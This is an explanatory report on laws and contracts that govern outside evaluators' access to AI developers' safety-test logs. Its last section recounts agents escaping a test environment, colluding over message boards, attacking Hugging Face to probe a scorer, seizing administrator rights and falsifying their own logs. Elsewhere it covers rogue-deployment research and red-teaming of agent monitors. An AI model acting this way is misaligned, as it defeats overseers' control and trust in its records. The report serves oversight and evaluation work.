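Large developers also report to the state on models that only their own staff use. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, explains that these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every quarter. Developers must publish reports only when they release a model, so without this rule a company could run a dangerous model internally for months before the law required it to tell anyone.

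SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", with no description or reason. If SB 53 covered that appendix, Anthropic would have to provide both elsewhere.

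The accepted reasons for redaction are much the same as those developers already gave, and the developer still decides which redactions are necessary. A written justification is still useful, because a reviewer can find a mislabelled redaction only if the developer has given a reason for it. In its review, METR found that one of the four passages Anthropic had labelled as redacted to protect intellectual property contained none.

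The developer must keep the unredacted material for five years. This requirement preserves the passages removed from a document, but not necessarily the evidence behind the document. If a developer publishes a risk summary with two paragraphs blacked out, keeping the full summary would seem to satisfy the rule, even if the developer had deleted every test transcript. Someone comparing the two versions later could judge whether the redactions were fair, but not whether the summary was accurate.

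SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). For the largest developers, that is small next to the EU's 3% of turnover, although reputational damage might cost them more.

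The rule could be hard to apply, as Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows. METR judged one of the company's sentences about the results inaccurate, but the sentence would be illegal only if a court also found that the error was material, that it concerned catastrophic risk, and that the company had not written the sentence both reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic would have a plausible defense because it had disclosed in the system card that some employees first answered differently.

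The prohibition also makes precise claims legally riskier than vague ones. If a developer states that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges and the logs show 21, the Attorney General has a strong case. If it states only that the risk of helping with cyberattacks is "low", there may be no record that could contradict it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to be vague, although Zhao's method needs precise claims. Requiring summaries of the results limits this problem a little, because a developer can't rely on adjectives alone.

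SB 53 gives researchers and journalists no right to read a developer's logs. Some logs might reach a court if the Attorney General sues the developer, and the law's whistleblower provisions give some protection to an employee who has read the logs and reports a problem.

### What survived in New York

The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. This requirement came closer than anything in SB 53 to what outside evaluators need. Developers would have had to record every setting needed to rerun a test, which would have changed ordinary practice a great deal because published results usually leave some out. But the clause did not require developers to share these records, so third parties would still have needed some way to get them.

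Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Version signed in March 2026 |
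|---|---|---|
| Records detailed enough for replication | In the bill passed in June 2025 | Probably gone |
| Third-party audit | In earlier drafts | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | In earlier drafts | Dropped |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Included | Kept |
| Civil fines | Higher | Lower |

The last four rows come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The first is an inference. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended Act closely tracks SB 53 in many respects, and SB 53 has no replication clause. Cooley also finds a few important differences, so the amended text is worth checking before relying on the clause or ignoring it.

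New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer can't avoid it just by having its offices elsewhere. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes two tiers of duties that start on January 1, 2027. Frontier developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

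The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, which is generally 15 days. A developer will often have to report before it understands what happened, and its first account may be wrong. Anthropic, for example, took two months to withdraw its explanation of why its models had attacked real systems. Hochul's agreement with the legislature allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in one situation, when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A statement like that would make every early report more useful.

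New York's main advantage over California may be its regulator. The amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, and large developers will pay assessments that fund the oversight. The department could use its rules to specify what a disclosure about testing must contain. The limits of its authority will determine whether it could also restore the replication duty, and a developer might well challenge such a rule in court.

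### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called corporate "self-policing".

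The page sets out four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and have controls to stop them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

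Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

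The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards do, which is a little odd because accountants need suitable criteria before they accept a job. An AI auditor could use its own criteria in the meantime, but six auditors might then use six different sets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a large say in how their auditors judge them.

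Under the accord, the auditor will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which is also a narrower task than checking safety claims. A company's system card could overstate the results of a test even if its monitoring worked as intended, and the accord would not require the auditor to identify the error.

None of the four layers specifies which records the auditor may read, whether it can keep copies, or whether the public will ever see its report. The company and its auditor will have to settle these points by contract, so an audit could range from a full reading of the logs to a few hours of presentations.

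A company that misses a deadline in the voluntary accord breaks no law. But if a large developer falsely announced that an auditor had cleared its safeguards against a catastrophe, SB 53's ban on false statements might apply. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Who outside government can read the logs

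None of these instruments gives an ordinary researcher, journalist or customer a right to read the logs of a developer's safety tests. Outsiders whom a regulator appoints or the developer brings in come closest to having that right.

| Instrument | Who outside government might read logs | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Possibly a business that uses a high-risk system | Logs of the system in use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
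| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Independent experts, including the scientific panel | Only if the Commission requests the logs and shares them; Article 92 itself covers access to the model |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Experts and auditors whom the AI Office appoints | For systems under the AI Office's supervision; the findings go to authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators who work with the developer | Only for developers that choose to follow the Code |
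| SB 53 | Nobody by right | The public gets summaries and learns whether outside evaluators took part |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No outside auditor, since lawmakers dropped the audit | The public gets risk documents |
| White House accord | The auditor that each company hires | Voluntary, with access left to the company and the auditor |

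## What to put in a contract for access to logs

Evaluators have no general legal right to read a developer's test logs, so they usually depend on a contract. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their results less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define the word.

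### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access on terms close to those of its own staff. They have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

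METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

News reports differ on whether the narrow categories limit what METR can read or what it can publish. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA gives nearly the same list, but as material Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. Both may be true, but a drafter should treat the two limits separately, because METR can tell readers whether a redacted passage mattered only if it has read the passage. CNA also introduces its list with "such as", so there may be other categories.

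Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions | None reported |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. That puts SecureBio in an awkward position, because the company it is reviewing will decide whether it gets them. Anthropic's reason for waiting, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship.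 A new evaluator may well misread the evidence, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without having the power to block publication.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

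Evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's stated position is fairly close to this. OpenAI says the developer and assessor should agree on scope and access beforehand and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and that the assessor should control the findings. The main dispute is over who decides what counts as sensitive.

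### Weak and strong clauses

The deadlines in this table are suggestions.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | What the weak version can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The evaluator runs agreed tests | The evaluator checks named public claims and follows any lead that bears on them | A false claim that the tests don't touch |
| Records | The developer supplies "relevant" transcripts | The evaluator picks from a list of every run and receives regular log checkpoints | Crashed, abandoned or embarrassing runs |
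| Models | Released models only | Every model that staff use, with its raw reasoning | A more dangerous model that only staff use |
| Interviews | The developer picks the staff and sends an observer | The evaluator picks them and talks to them in private | Disagreement inside the company |
| Premises and equipment | Presentations and shared screens | A desk, a company laptop and the risk team's search tools | Records that the evaluator doesn't know to ask for |
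| Computing budget | "Reasonable" usage | Enough runs to test the claimed failure rate | Rare failures |
| Confidentiality | Everything non-public, forever | A closed list of categories, with end dates; the evaluator's tests are confidential too | Almost anything |
| Redaction | Anything non-public, without notice | Named categories, with a reason for each redaction and a right to dispute it | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
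| Publication | The developer approves the text | The developer has seven days to point out errors, then the evaluator publishes | An unwelcome conclusion |
| Payment | The fee is due once the developer accepts the report | The developer pays in advance, or a third party pays, and the report discloses it | Pressure to soften the findings |
| Duration | A short window before release | Continuing access, with a new review after a major release or incident | Whatever happens after the window closes |
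| Termination | Either side may leave at any time, in silence | 60 days' notice; the evaluator may announce the exit and publish its findings so far | A review that the developer stopped because it was going badly |

### Questions, records and models

In September 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with API access over ten business days, to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. A reader who learns only that METR evaluated Opus 5.5 could easily assume that METR had checked Anthropic's safety claims.

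A contract can prevent this by quoting the claims the evaluator will check. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public.

The records clause determines who picks the transcripts. In the Heron-2 audit, the developer left out 12 of 412 test runs. An evaluator who draws 50 runs at random from all 412 has a 79% chance of getting at least one of those 12, whereas a developer who picks the 50 can avoid them all. The list of runs should come from a system that the test team doesn't control, such as the computing cluster's usage records, because otherwise the developer could leave the same 12 runs off the list.

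Investigating an incident may also require more than transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. A contract that covers only test logs would leave out the training records they need for the last of these.

Restricting the evaluator to released models can change the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, whereas the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure included models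 Anthropic had not released.

The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, given that the 95% confidence interval for 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But the unreleased models may matter more than this gap suggests. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The results from internal models make that reading untenable.

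### Staff, equipment and computing power

Interviews help an evaluator interpret figures that look impressive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

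Developers worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion is having the developer's employees watch evaluators work. This is reasonable when an evaluator is handling documents, but it would be a serious problem in an interview. For example, an employee who had opposed raising the risk level in Anthropic's August report might not want to explain why in front of a colleague. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews.

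Whether logs stay on the developer's machines is partly a question of security. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers began a sustained attack on it in early May 2026. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to phish METR's staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a developer would still have good reason to keep its most sensitive logs on its own machines.

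If evaluators read the logs on a developer's laptop, the developer can see what they open and search for. The contract should allow only security staff to monitor this activity and let evaluators keep their notes off the laptop. Evaluators could also take away a hash of each transcript they rely on, so they can tell if the developer later changes it.

The computing budget limits which claims an evaluator can test. By Kaur's method, ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent prompts. If a developer caps usage at 60 runs a day, an evaluator with ten business days gets 600 runs. Even if none of them fails, the evaluator can only rule out failure rates above about one in 200. A drafter can avoid arguing over what is "reasonable" by calculating the number of runs needed to test the failure rate the developer claims.

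### Confidentiality, redaction and publication

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Most technology companies have similar clauses, and whether this one is harmless depends on how it defines "confidential". If the definition covers everything non-public, the developer can effectively veto almost every detail that would make the evaluator's report useful.

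An evaluator has to offer something in return for a narrower definition. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR, and limits who knows what. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read the most sensitive material, on site and under a stricter agreement. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is a sensible precaution for individuals, but evaluators are scarce, and applying it to whole organizations would limit each one to a single developer, which it would then have a strong incentive to please.

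*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement has to protect the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model, and explores cryptography and secure hardware as ways to do both. If the evaluator's questions go through the developer's API, they end up on the developer's servers, so a contract should at least forbid the developer to read them or train on them.

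Anthropic alone has used very different terms with METR within three months:

| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of API access, among other evidence | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Systems much like those open to the risk teams | Narrowly defined redactions |
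| Report on the pace of research, November | Training and computing data, results of unreleased models, interviews | Could redact anything non-public |

The November report came out after the embedded team was announced, but on weaker terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said work on the report had begun well before the announcement and was separate from the embedded team's. As of November 5, METR's *Updates* included no report from the embedded team, so outsiders cannot yet judge how the narrower redaction clause works.

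Anthropic used the broader clause heavily. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

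McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was studying. The second reason is serious, but it supports the same redactions as the company's commercial interest, and the public can't tell which reason led to a given redaction. A strong clause would require a separate reason for each redaction and let someone else, such as a regulator or a second evaluator, read the full text. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

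Even the broad clause did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day on similar terms, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers are probably better served by an independent conclusion without the evidence than by the evidence with a conclusion that the developer has edited.

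### Payment and time

METR did the Opus 5.5 evaluation unpaid, which it could afford because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator that depends on fees is in a weaker position, particularly if the developer can refuse to pay for a report it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose all financial relationships, and want standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

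METR had about eleven weeks for its November report, from August 12 to October 29. Its understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times in that period, Infobae reports, and METR still had little confidence in its conclusion that there were no major obstacles for the next 12 months. With a two-week contract, METR might have published a view it later dropped.

Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after a major release or serious incident. The contract therefore needs to continue after the first report.

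### How METR handled four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

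The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or anonymized.
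4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments.

No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a report of over 300 pages, so the companies evidently allowed a lot of information to be included.

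Splitting control in this way protects the conclusions better than the facts behind them. A company that had read its private report knew which details looked bad and could get them removed. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

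Companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't rule out that a fifth took part and then withdrew. Letting companies leave this way probably made it easier to recruit them for a first attempt. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and could remove this doubt by announcing the participants on the first day.

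### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which a drafter can use to match access to the confidence that readers need:

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Access needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best that developers grant today | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
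| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deeper access across the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

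The non-public information includes the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of it an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope as well as its level.

METR's embedded team looks closest to AAL-2, since its work covers the company's incidents and practices as well as its models. The team has much more access than the evaluator in the Heron-2 example, but it also relies on records that the developer keeps. Unless an outsider has witnessed the signed logs, the team's evidence score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale would also be 1. Even a contract for employee-level access should therefore provide for log checkpoints from the first day and, ideally, a second log that the developer doesn't keep.

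### What happens when the developer changes its mind

According to UA.News, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR. "Evaluators have this very privileged access," Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters, but they know "that it comes at a cost".

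In its account of the four-company pilot, METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that this affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An evaluator with a legal right of access might have dropped some of those claims too, since they were weak. The high bar for objecting to redactions is more worrying, because a reader can't tell which redactions METR would have contested if it didn't rely on these relationships.

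The best argument for contracts is that they can move faster than statutes and allow deeper access. Anthropic dropped its reported demand for editorial control in ten days, while the EU has postponed its logging duty for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. SB 53 would not have given any of these employees a right to that access.

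The argument for contracts is convincing on speed and depth but much weaker on unwelcome findings, which a developer has the most reason to suppress. METR's November review is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but METR disagreed only in part and still considered the risk low. A harsher verdict would be a better test of that tolerance.

A contract can discourage a developer from withdrawing by requiring 60 days' notice and allowing the evaluator to announce the exit and publish what it has found. Ending the contract would then draw attention to the findings. Standard terms across the industry would also help, because a developer that asked for weaker ones would have to explain why. These terms bind only companies that sign. Nvidia and xAI both promised outside assessment in the White House accord, but neither is among the companies named in METR's pilot.

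## How outsiders examined OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking challenges escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The intrusion ended on July 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

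OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found in the company's logs. It also explains how they got the logs, how they looked for gaps and which of their own mistakes they caught, so it is useful to anyone planning a similar inquiry.

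### What the two sides agreed

On July 29 they settled on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

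The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published that week. OpenAI asked for the seventh. A "yes" to that one shifts some of the blame from OpenAI to the test, ExploitGym, but the question was fair because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were the ones that usually looked for ways to cheat.

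OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. These dates left out similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the agents' actions after July 13, which included compromising parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

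The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had to ask staff for data because they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

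OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, whereas Anthropic's later terms for METR's embedded team allow only narrowly defined redactions. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased many of the others and marked the parts they weren't sure they had understood. They left out at least one of the others because they didn't trust their reading of it enough to paraphrase it.

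The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Many of the notes specify what OpenAI removed, such as details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a note on one graph, the investigators may have rounded the numbers "in some way that we are intentionally not describing".

### How more transcripts changed the report

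OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; a dump of 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Little with confidence, because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data or what was missing |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to analyze them and question staff | How the agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
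| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search, some of which they already had | Who wrote and read which messages, how the agents' joint projects developed, and roughly how much was missing |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. They broke down into more than 70,000 distinct messages and files.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This method finds interesting transcripts quickly, but an outsider can't tell how many relevant ones it missed. The later search used a much simpler rule, returning every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved that was dated July 7–13 and contained both the address of the main message board and the two letters agents began their messages with.

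A simple search rule has more predictable gaps. This rule would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board. The two sets together held about 1,300 different transcripts, which implies that the simple search missed around 100 of the original 285. An investigator should therefore ask for both kinds of search.

On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed but optional request for broader data. They were willing to continue without it if their report could clearly describe what was missing, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling everything would have taken much longer. In their August 7 draft, the investigators therefore warned that the 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. On August 12 OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample and invited them back to see a more complete set.

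OpenAI deserves some credit for providing more data, since nothing in the published terms obliged it to. The order of events also suggests that the investigators had some leverage because they were free to describe gaps in the evidence. A developer that refuses a request for data may reconsider if the investigators would otherwise publish a warning that most of the evidence is missing.

The extra transcripts helped the investigators correct some basic misunderstandings. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others, so a report published after the second visit could have missed one of the main coordinators.

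According to Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigators also discovered on the second-to-last day that agents had been falsifying their own logs. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see. They couldn't rule out more extensive falsification, which might have been harder to spot. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

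The logs also showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers to the test, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Before examining the logs, Cotra had thought the agents were trying to steal the answers, as early news reports said.

An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate.

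### How to test for missing transcripts

The investigators could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. Every message had a sender, so they could pick messages at random and look for the point in a transcript where an agent wrote each one. The share they couldn't find would show roughly how much was missing from the transcripts.

They first tried this on the 285 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, 15 were about the Hugging Face attack, and they found the senders of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. With only 15 messages to go on, the true share of traceable messages could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI therefore took 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Some searches probably failed even though the transcript was there, so the true figure was a little higher,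 perhaps 30%.

With the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators drew another 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In some of the six cases, the agent's transcript ended before it sent the message. Two of the messages came from one agent that had lost part of its record when its computing environment reset. In its later reasoning, the agent remarked on seeing messages that it had written but did not remember sending. (The investigators' breakdown of the six adds up to seven, probably because they counted one message from an automated script twice.)

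Kaur's formula for clean test results also applies here. If 3% of all messages were untraceable, the chance of tracing every message in a random sample of 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. So if all 100 can be traced, an investigator can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of all messages are untraceable.

If the sample contains *k* gaps, the investigator finds the missing share at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer gaps is 5%:

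| Gaps in a sample of 100 | Upper limit on the missing share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10.2% |
| 7 | 12.7% |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. They failed to identify one sender in a sample of 100, so their best estimate was 99%, but the sample alone supports only "over 95%". They also concluded that their transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity, because many were incomplete. They found seven gaps, so the best estimate was 93%, and the true figure could be as low as about 87%. This is consistent with a separate estimate that 3–4% of the activity was lost to resets.

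The agents behind 95% of the messages could be fewer than 95% of the agents. A random message is more likely to come from an agent that wrote a lot, so the test could easily miss one that posted once or only read the board. A better test for missing agents would be to pick some at random from a list of all the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments, then ask for their transcripts.

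The test also depends on how completely the message board recorded the agents' communication. The agents used other channels too, though both OpenAI and the investigators thought these carried only a small part of it. By July 20, when OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it, so they may have been able to delete messages. The investigators found no successful deletions in the transcripts they had, but those went only up to July 13.

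A sample like this measures completeness only if the developer is honest about both the transcripts and the messages. OpenAI supplied both, and a dishonest developer could remove an agent's transcript together with everything the agent had posted. Hugging Face's own records are harder for OpenAI to influence. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on July 13, which matches the transcripts. It also counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. An investigator could look for a random sample of those actions in OpenAI's transcripts.

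### An AI model did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The computing credits came to about $300 per transcript.

For this to work, OpenAI also had to raise the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also had to switch off the filters that restrict Sol's use for hacking, because they were interfering with the analysis of logs full of hacking. A contract for reading logs should cover both the limit and the filters, since an evaluator could otherwise have every transcript but no practical way to read them.

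Sol was an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. It also made many mistakes:

- It left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
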